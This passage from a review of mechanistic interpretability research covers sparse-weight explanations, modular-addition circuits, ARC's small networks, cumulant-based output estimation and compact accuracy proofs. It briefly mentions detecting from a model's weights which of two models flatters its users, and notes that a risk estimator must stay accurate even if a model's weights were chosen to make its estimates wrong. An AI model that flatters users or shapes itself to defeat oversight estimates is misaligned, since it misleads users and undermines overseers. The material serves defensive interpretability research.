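3. For each function, restore the weight only where the function returns "true", and measure how much of the lost performance comes back. This is the recovery.
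4. Restore the weight only where the function returns "false". This is the inverse, and it should be low.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it only at the positions where the function returns "true" lowers the loss to 2.342, the recovery is 80%. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.349, the inverse is 10%. A weight passes if recovery is at least 75%, the inverse is at most 25%, and the function returns "true" at no more than half of all positions. A function that chose half the positions at random would score about 50% on both measures.

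The best function then had to work on new text. The "robust" column counts only weights whose average score over ten further samples was reliably high.

| Model | Original text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

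The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so the 9.6% of nonzero weights that passed are only about 0.2% of all its weights, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. Sparse training therefore raises the pass rate among nonzero weights by greatly reducing the number that can't be described, not by producing more that can.

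Some descriptions were very precise. One weight mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seemed simply to detect digits had separate connections for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the string-closing circuit, the connections into the double-quote and single-quote neurons scored 0.99 and 0.98, but another connection into the double-quote neuron scored 0.

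Most of the nonzero weights failed the robust test even in the sparse models. Many had effects too small to measure reliably, but only about a quarter passed even among the weights with the largest effects. Some failures may be due to the rules rather than the weights. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. Such Python functions also can't easily express meaning or track a long passage. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order. A weight that passes is still only partly explained, because the rule describes when the weight matters but doesn't describe what it does.

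### What readable networks can say about ordinary ones

Researchers who use parameter decomposition have to show that the pieces they find are the ones the network uses. In a sparse or bilinear network, the pieces are the weights themselves or follow from them by exact algebra. But when researchers choose a small circuit from such a network, it is again uncertain whether the network uses those pieces. Drori's nonsense circuit has the same weakness as the six subcomponents that predicted "her". A commenter on Drori's post suggested a similar remedy, removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes.

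The main disadvantage of sparse training is the amount of computation it requires. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense ones of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. They don't expect the method to produce a readable frontier model. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still put the method's limit at tens of millions of nonzero weights. Bilinear layers need much less computation, but no one has yet shown that a large bilinear model can be read from end to end.

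Readable networks can be used to check methods meant for ordinary ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories that has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but uses only eight at a time. A language model's descriptions of these neurons predicted when they were active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. The researchers then tested how well a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder could recover the neurons in one layer. The cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest direction found averaged 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. They also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

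Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. They changed the sparse model's dimension that represents quote type from double to single, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. This suggests that the dense model represents quote type in a related way, but the training had pushed the two models to match, and the researchers tried only two such edits.

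Results from models without bridges, however, give little support to the idea that a circuit found in a sparse network will also be present in a dense one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to choose the next step in simple logic proofs. The circuits shared few connections, sometimes close to the number expected by chance. Their attention heads overlapped much more, but most of that overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, since separately trained networks can do the same thing with differently labelled parts.

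Special training may also be less necessary than it seems. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Another option is to make only part of an existing model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention patterns and reports that specific behaviours then involve fewer components. Like converting TinyLlama to bilinear layers, this starts from a model people already use, but researchers end up reading a slightly altered version of it.

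## Working out a whole small network from its weights

Even a readable language model does so many things that researchers can explain only one circuit at a time. They have a chance of explaining a whole network if it does a single simple task. They have come closest with modular addition, where trained weights follow a formula that shows why the network gets the right answer. For some other simple tasks, they cannot fully explain even a network with a few hundred weights.

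### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. For a modulus n, the network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and n − 1, and scores every possible answer c. Each possible value of a has its own input, which is 1 if a has that value and 0 otherwise. A separate set of inputs does the same for b. A hidden unit therefore has one incoming weight for each value of a, one for each value of b, and one outgoing weight for each answer.

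Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a formula for weights that solve the task when hidden units square their totals. Each unit has a frequency k, which is a whole number, and w = 2πk/n. Its weights are three waves:

- cos(wa + p) from each value of a;
- cos(wb + q) from each value of b;
- cos(wc + r) to each answer c.

The phases p, q and r shift the waves sideways. When the unit squares its total, the result includes twice the product of the two incoming cosines, which is

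2 cos(wa + p) cos(wb + q) = cos(w(a + b) + p + q) + cos(w(a − b) + p − q).

The first term on the right contains the sum a + b. Multiplying it by the outgoing weight gives

½ cos(w(a + b − c) + p + q − r) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + p + q + r).

The useful part is ½ cos(w(a + b − c) + p + q − r). If r = p + q, the phases cancel and leave ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. This happens in every unit, so the useful parts add up. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) points out that every other wave still contains a phase, such as 2p or p − q. If p and q vary randomly from unit to unit, these waves nearly cancel when summed over many units.

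A single frequency separates the answers poorly. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the right answer is c = 1. With k = 1, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1 for c = 1 and 0.87 for the wrong answer c = 2. With k = 5, it is 1 for c = 1 and −0.87 for c = 2, so adding the two frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If n is odd and the network uses every frequency from 1 to (n − 1)/2 equally, the sum is (n − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong answer.

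Now suppose we draw each unit's r at random, independently of p and q. Every outgoing weight is still a cosine with a random phase, so its distribution is the same as before. But p + q − r is now random too, so the useful parts cancel along with everything else, and the network does no better than chance. Comparing r with only p or only q wouldn't reveal the change, because p + q is independent of each of them when p and q are random, so we need all three phases to tell whether the network can add.

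### The phases of trained networks

In Gromov's trained networks, p + q − r was strongly concentrated around zero. The networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the formula needs when its phases are random. Gromov's explanation is that training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better.

ReLU networks learn a different wave but line up the phases in the same way. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 ReLUs to add modulo 97. The incoming weights of most units were close to square waves, which jump between two values. Among these units, r and p + q had a correlation of 0.9986. Setting the other units' outputs to zero changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

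In networks that Swaroop built from formulas, square incoming waves worked slightly better than cosines with 256 ReLUs (98.5% accuracy compared with 97.9%), but much worse with 64 squaring units (80% compared with 96%).

Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong. They got only 0.40% of unseen sums right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then read each unit's frequency and three phases from its weights and replaced the unit's 291 weights with ideal waves built from those values. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights, to rule out that the ideal waves alone produce the right answers. The original weights therefore contained most of a working method for addition, despite the networks' low accuracy. But the rebuilt networks are different networks, and their success doesn't explain why the original ones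 fail.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that use the same incoming weights for both numbers. This makes p equal to q, so the condition becomes r = 2p. The phases then drop out of two of the unwanted waves, ¼ cos(w(2a − c) + p − q) and ¼ cos(w(2b − c) + q − p), so these waves no longer cancel. He, Wang and colleagues proved that the scores then have false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, half as high as the true one. When such a network adds 3 and 5 modulo 23, it gives its highest score to 8 but also raises the scores of 6 and 10.

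The proof assumes squaring units, but He and colleagues have good evidence that it is relevant to ReLUs. They trained a network with 512 ReLUs, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4% with z or z³, which is chance level for 23 possible answers. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the z/2 terms cancel across the network, so the output depends on the absolute value terms.

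### Why training finds these waves

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues showing that the aligned waves are optimal in one sense. A network's margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong one. Every network that has at least 4(n − 1) squaring units and maximizes the margin for weights of a limited size has cosine weights with r = p + q and uses every frequency. However, the theorem uses an unusual measure of weight size, and it does not show that ordinary training reaches this solution.

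He and colleagues analysed how training proceeds from very small random weights. Each unit begins with a mixture of all the frequencies, which at first grow independently. A frequency grows faster if it starts larger and its phases start close to alignment. One frequency eventually dominates the unit, and which one depends on the random starting weights.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves are relevant to modular addition, because it splits the weights into waves from the start. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the training-data statistics that most influence the first changes to the weights.

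The choice of waves can also make an orderly network look disorderly. Gromov's networks learned to multiply modulo n, but Gromov had no formula for their weights. Later researchers found that networks trained on multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to because the weights were analyzed using waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 has an exponent. The numbers 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the weights of a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 consist of a few clean waves.

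### A transformer that adds, and a dispute about how

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They split its embedding matrix into sine and cosine waves and found that only six frequencies had large amplitudes, five of which the rest of the network used. They then multiplied the matrices that lead from the 512 MLP units to the output scores. The product consisted almost entirely of ten components, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the product's size.

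The ten channels suggest a specific calculation, because

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The composed map supplies cos(wc) and sin(wc), so the MLP units should supply cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). To check this, Nanda and colleagues had to run the network. The expected waves explained 93% to 98% of the variation in what each channel read. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered its loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all others slightly improved performance.

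This transformer memorized its training examples early but began to answer unseen ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a kind of delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the waves had formed gradually before the jump, and that the jump happened while a penalty on large weights was removing the memorized answers.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that similar transformers can use a different algorithm. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. In the "Clock" algorithm, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues' network, the transformer adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying their sines and cosines. In the "Pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle their midpoint is in. This gives the scores an extra factor:

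- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c));
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Zhong and colleagues tested a transformer whose attention was constant, keeping only one circle of its embeddings at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. One circle gave 33% accuracy, but three together gave 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the correct answer's score depended much less on the distance between a and b.

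Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each frequency, they studied the totals that reach the MLP units before the ReLU. In both the "Clock" and the "Pizza" network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the totals formed a filled disc, the shape midpoints would form. They proved that the phases p and q determine this shape. If p = q in every unit, the totals form a disc, and if p and q are independent, they form a torus (the surface of a ring), which takes four dimensions. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

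*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes all these networks as versions of one procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only the right answer is in every group. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly: if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. McCracken and colleagues showed that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. They found that networks with trainable embeddings or several hidden layers use few frequencies, while networks with one hidden layer and no embeddings use all of them.

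All these researchers agree that the weights form waves and that the final scores peak at a + b. They disagree about the step in between, and about how much two mechanisms must differ to count as two algorithms. A broader description fits more networks but predicts less about each one. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b, and their two main examples scored 0.17 and 0.85. Predicting which sums are hard for a network requires knowing about that difference, even if both networks follow the same general procedure.

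### From ten weights to 432

Modular addition has an unusually tidy solution. AlgZoo's networks have far fewer weights than those trained on modular addition, but most of these smaller networks are harder to explain. The ones ARC has studied most are those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The trained ten-weight network approximates the computation that the hand-built version does exactly. ARC first rescaled its hidden units so that the input weights became +1 and −1. It then used the signs of the weights, and which hidden weights were larger than 1, to prove that the difference between the two scores is always a0x0 − a1x1, where a0 and a1 are positive and depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four regions, a0 and a1 differ in ways that can't cause a mistake. In the two regions that contain the line x0 = x1, they agree to within about one part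 in 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore slightly tilted from the correct line, and inputs between the two get the wrong answer. These inputs make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, or one in 13,000, which matches the measured error rate.

The next network has four hidden units and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Longer sequences produce exponentially more regions, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking each region separately. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, and the analysis led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

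The third network reads ten numbers with 16 hidden units and 432 weights, and it is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its units have a clear function. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. If R and N are their current values and x is the next number, their weights give approximately

new R = ReLU(R + N) and new N = ReLU(x − R − N).

R + N is never negative, so the new R is simply the old sum. The new N is the amount by which x exceeds the old sum, or zero if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore whichever is larger, x or the old sum. Since both units start at zero, R + N is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. With inputs 2, 5 and 3, the units behave as follows:

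| Input | R (unit 2) | N (unit 4) | R + N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more units use this running maximum. Unit 7 computes ReLU(R + N − x), the new maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 computes ReLU(R − x). R is one step behind, so unit 6 gives the largest number excluding the one before the latest, minus the latest number. Unit 1 adds the old values of units 2, 4 and 6 and subtracts unit 7 and x. The running maximum cancels, and the result leaves out the number two places before the latest.

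These maxima are useful because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with all ten maxima. It was 99% accurate but needed 22 hidden units, six more than the trained network has.

When ARC published its analysis in January 2026, it couldn't explain the other 11 units. Most of them have strong connections to many other units, so no small group can be solved on its own. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. And the weights in the derivation are only approximately 0, 1 and −1, which causes errors that grow as units build on other units. Knowing what five units compute was not enough to explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time.

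### Turning transformers into short programs

Solving units by hand is slow, so researchers have also tried to automate the work. Bakalova (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, describes a method that rewrites small transformers as programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and the method uses a dialect called D-RASP. It works in two stages:

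1. Translate the transformer into a program with the same outputs, treating layer normalization as linear. The number of operations grows exponentially with the number of layers.
2. Remove the operations that have little effect on the output, and replace the remaining matrices and MLP layers with simple operations from a library where possible.

One of the resulting programs finds the most frequent character in a string by counting how often each character appears and choosing the one with the highest count. Another, an induction head, copies strings that have no repeated characters. A third checks brackets nested up to four deep by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The short programs kept more than 90% of the original models' performance.

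The method often worked for transformers that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data, but failed for transformers that couldn't. Perhaps a model needs a general rule to work at any length, and a general rule can be written as a short program. A model that fails on longer inputs may have no short program to find, although the method could also have failed because its library was too limited. The method doesn't rely on weights alone, because it runs the model to decide which operations to remove.

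### Giving a language model the weights as text

Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could often tell what a small network does from its weights, printed as plain text. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, using more attempts and grading rules written in advance. The table compares the results, but it doesn't rank the two models because most of the networks differed between the studies.

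| Question about the weights | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which video game does the network play? | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does the image generator draw? | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Which language did the text model learn? | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which attention heads copy text? | Exact for all 3 models | Included the main head in 15 of 15 attempts |
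| Which of two models flatters its users? | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

Claude did best when it could calculate with the weights. For the question about copying, Kundu removed the embeddings from three text models and gave Claude a programming tool, but didn't let it run the models. Without any hint about the method, Claude used essentially the same composed maps and composition scores that Elhage and colleagues had used to analyse induction heads. In every attempt, each head that Claude named copied more strongly than every head it left out.

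Claude guessed that all three of these models had learned English, but one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Latin letters. All five of its correct answers therefore came from the English model.

The video game networks took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. Claude correctly found the bytes with the largest weights, then identified Breakout and Pong by recalling what those bytes store in each game. It never recognized Ms. Pac-Man, because the heavily weighted bytes matched no layout it remembered.

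Kundu also tested networks for simple control tasks, adding unused inputs and outputs so that they all had the same shape. This happened to be the shape normally used for the task LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with another shape, Claude was right in all seven answers where it considered unused inputs and wrong in the other 21.

Ahmed found a similar reliance on familiar answers after scrambling the weights within every layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which reduced its accuracy to 7.8%. Claude correctly reported that the usual division between vehicles and animals was missing, and its confidence that the network had learned CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 45%. But CIFAR-10 was still its best guess, and Claude didn't identify the scrambling.

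Editing a network seems like a stronger test of understanding than naming its task, but an edit can succeed without that understanding. One network never reached the goal in the task MountainCar until Claude changed its weights in a single reply, after which it succeeded every time. Every control network that Claude repaired or wrote from scratch used a known textbook method, so Claude could have installed that method without understanding the original weights.

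Both language models also improved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. They could inspect its weights and run it on a limited number of practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to one direction written by two MLP layers and removed it, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude made the model's choice of words more random and adjusted how readily it wrote "Wait" or stopped reasoning, without changing the internal layers. This raised the score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. In Kundu's tests, the added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Since two quite different edits fixed the same problem, a successful edit is weak evidence that its author found the cause.

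## Testing whether an account of the weights predicts behaviour

Other tests of an account of the weights can be as misleading as a successful edit. The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. The account reads plausibly. This is weak evidence, since transformers with random weights also yield features that look interpretable.
2. The account fits the trained network better than a shuffled copy. It must then depend on how the weights are arranged, but it may still describe the arrangement wrongly.
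3. The account survives ablation. Removing the parts it treats as unimportant barely changes the output, and removing the others does. The test is much harder to pass if an adversary chooses what to remove.
4. The account predicts what an edit will do before anyone makes it. For instance, swapping the directions that two subcomponents write should exchange two completions and leave other text alone.
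5. The account predicts the network's average behaviour without running it. This is the most demanding test, because anything important that the account leaves out can make the prediction wrong.

The order isn't strict. The account can predict an average correctly even if it is wrong about one mechanism, and editing the weights might reveal that mistake.

The third test can refute an explanation, but passing it is weak evidence that the explanation is correct. Studies of networks that combine permutations illustrate this. Such a network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in a row. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that these networks multiply matrices that represent the reorderings. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that each unit responds to whether the result belongs to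 a certain set, such as the reorderings that send the first object to third place. They supported this by altering parts of the network and measuring the effects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made the same alterations to a network that the set-based explanation could not fit, and the effects were in the same direction.

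### Matching random sampling

ARC compares the mean squared error of mechanistic estimates, which are deduced from a network's weights, with that of random sampling using the same compute. For an average over N random inputs, the mean squared error is the variance of a single result divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as much compute.

The trained ten-weight network has an error rate of one in 13,000. Measuring that rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million tries, while ARC's derivation took a handful of calculations.

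A single estimate can be right by luck. For example, 44 of the 72 arrangements of the hand-built network have an accuracy of exactly 50%, which anyone could have guessed. ARC therefore judges a method by its average error over many networks. Researchers can produce these networks by training from different random starts or by adding noise to one network's weights.

ARC conjectures that, for any amount of compute, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable advice about the network. This is a bold claim because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. There is little evidence from trained networks so far. ARC roughly matched sampling on the 32-weight network, but would regard matching it on the 432-weight network as a major breakthrough.

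### Counting coincidences in bits

An estimate can be accurate even when the explanation behind it is incomplete. ARC judges completeness with surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A fact with a probability of 1 in 2^k carries k bits of surprise, so learning whether a weight is positive or negative usually adds one bit. The total is the surprise of every fact checked for the explanation, plus the surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the explanation.

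For the trained ten-weight network, ARC counted as follows:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden units, which changes nothing | 0 |
| Check the signs of ten weights, and whether each of the four hidden weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Check which input has the larger coefficient in four of the six regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to within one part in 2^11 in the other two regions | 22 |
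| Surprise left in the accuracy | about 0 |

The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions nearly equal. ARC did not measure the optimization directly, so this is a judgement.

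The accounting penalizes explanations that merely list what a network does. The optimization can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the limit for the 432-weight network is 13,824 bits. An explanation that used one bit for each linear region would exceed this limit if the network had more than 13,824 regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

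### Carrying averages through the layers

The most successful mechanistic estimates so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) predict the average of each output when the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, summarises the activations by their cumulants and carries this summary from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from being normally distributed.

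The version that stops at the second order works like this:

1. Start with the inputs, whose means are 0, variances 1 and covariances 0.
2. At each matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU, treat the unit's total as normally distributed, and calculate the mean and variance of its output.
4. For each pair of different units, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is on and by the probability that the second is on.
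5. Repeat for the remaining layers. The means after the last matrix are the estimates.

The third step has an exact formula. Suppose a ReLU's total has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let t = μ/σ. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t, then

average output = μΦ(t) + σφ(t),

average squared output = (μ² + σ²)Φ(t) + μσφ(t).

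For example, the total for a unit with incoming weights 0.6 and −0.8 and a bias of 1 has mean 1 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so t = 1, Φ(t) = 0.841 and φ(t) = 0.242. The unit's average output is 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083 and its average squared output is 1.925, so the output variance is about 0.75. Applying the ReLU to the average total would give only 1, because it ignores the inputs for which the ReLU raises a negative total to zero.

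Suppose the layer also has a second unit with weights 0.8 and 0.6 and the same bias. Its output has the same mean and variance as the first unit's, and the covariance between the two totals is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If a unit in the next layer adds the two outputs and has a bias of −2, its total has a mean of 0.167 and a variance of 1.50. The formula gives an average output of 0.577.

Swapping the second unit's weights doesn't change the histogram or each unit's mean and variance. But the covariance between the totals becomes 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, which shrinks to about −0.20 after the ReLUs. The next total then has a variance of only 1.11, and the estimated average output falls to 0.508. The exact averages for the two arrangements are 0.579 and 0.509, so the method predicts the effect of the swap closely.

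The small errors arise because the outputs of ReLUs aren't normally distributed, so later totals aren't exactly normal either. Higher-order versions correct for this. At each matrix, they multiply the table of third-order cumulants by three copies of W, and the table of fourth-order cumulants by four. At each activation, they keep only the leading terms of a series expansion.

Dropping terms is safe for pairs of different units in a wide layer, because their covariances shrink as the layer gets wider. A unit's own variance doesn't shrink, so the method treats terms that repeat a unit separately, as the exact variance formula above does. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, making the network wider no longer reduced the error. With both in place, the mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width and K is the highest order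 tracked.

### Results for random and trained networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples to establish the right answers. In networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in places by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was about 1,000. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling, and in narrow networks tracking more cumulants sometimes increased the error. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current software compares less well on running time, because some steps that involve little arithmetic take most of the time.

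The researchers also tested the method on rare events, which samples usually miss. They replaced the last ReLUs with thresholds that output 1 when the total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so each average output became the probability that the total exceeds 3. The third-order version used about as much compute as 5,695 samples, and its typical error was less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000.

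The method uses the particular weights of each network. Much of the theory of wide networks instead averages over all random choices of the weights, which requires knowing only their distribution. Here that average is zero for every output, because positive and negative output weights are equally likely. But in a particular network, each output has its own average over inputs. With one wide hidden layer, these averages vary across outputs with a standard deviation of about 0.8, and knowing only the weight distribution doesn't help predict any of that variation.

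These results don't show that the method can follow a learned mechanism, because a random network has learned nothing. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with the eventual goal of handling any trained network. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect to need the training history to find the structured part.

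A little evidence comes from networks in training. Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, training can use them in place of samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. They also note that Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) had already used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as digit recognition.

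ARC ultimately wants to train models until their estimated risk of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. The estimator would then have to stay accurate even if the model's weights were chosen to make its estimates wrong, which is much harder than being accurate for random weights.

### Proving that a network is accurate

A mechanistic estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount. A proof avoids this by guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input, which takes too long for most tasks and requires no understanding of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore judge an explanation by how much it shortens the proof and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one.

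In one study, researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The composed maps showed that the models do this with an attention head that attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. In the query-key map, one channel was about 600 times as strong as the next. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4.

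To turn this into a proof, the researchers first reduced the number of cases. Suppose the sequence is 5, 9, 40, 12. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. So if the network is right on every sequence made from 40, 12 and only one of 5 and 9, with 12 still last, it must also be right on this one. Shorter proofs also use the query-key map's simple structure and bound different parts of the calculation separately.

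| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Also bound parts of the calculation separately | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2^21 |

The last two rows differ because their proofs handle sums differently. If y lies between 0 and 1, the terms y and −y always sum to 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −1. The better proof moves the shared part of one term into the other before taking the minimum, which removes most of this gap.

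Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were tighter for transformers whose query-key map was closer to a single channel. This supports using such proofs to measure how well an explanation fits a network. The main difficulty is that small unexplained errors add up. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole query-key map with one channel and weaken the guarantee only slightly. When they instead simplified each of the matrices that make up the map, the proof had to allow for the worst combination of errors, and the guarantee became useless. In the real network the errors mostly didn't combine that way, but nobody had a short explanation of why.

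Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the same standard to 100 of the permutation networks. They built an ideal network from their explanation, calculated the lead of its score for the right answer over the next-highest score, and bounded the difference between the ideal and trained networks. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the trained network must be right. Because the ideal network treats all pairs of reorderings alike, one run is enough to find its lead.

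The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For about half of the networks, they guaranteed no accuracy. When the researchers inspected those networks, they found that many departed from the explanation. Their proofs based on the earlier set-based explanation guaranteed no accuracy for any network. The set-based explanation could still be true, since a better proof based on it might have guaranteed some accuracy.

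Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled a gap in the explanation of transformers that add. Earlier researchers had found which waves enter and leave the MLP layer, but had to run the layer on every input to confirm that it turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that each unit acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate an integral:

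∫ ReLU(cos(s + p)) cos(wc + 2p) dp = ⅔ cos(2s − wc),

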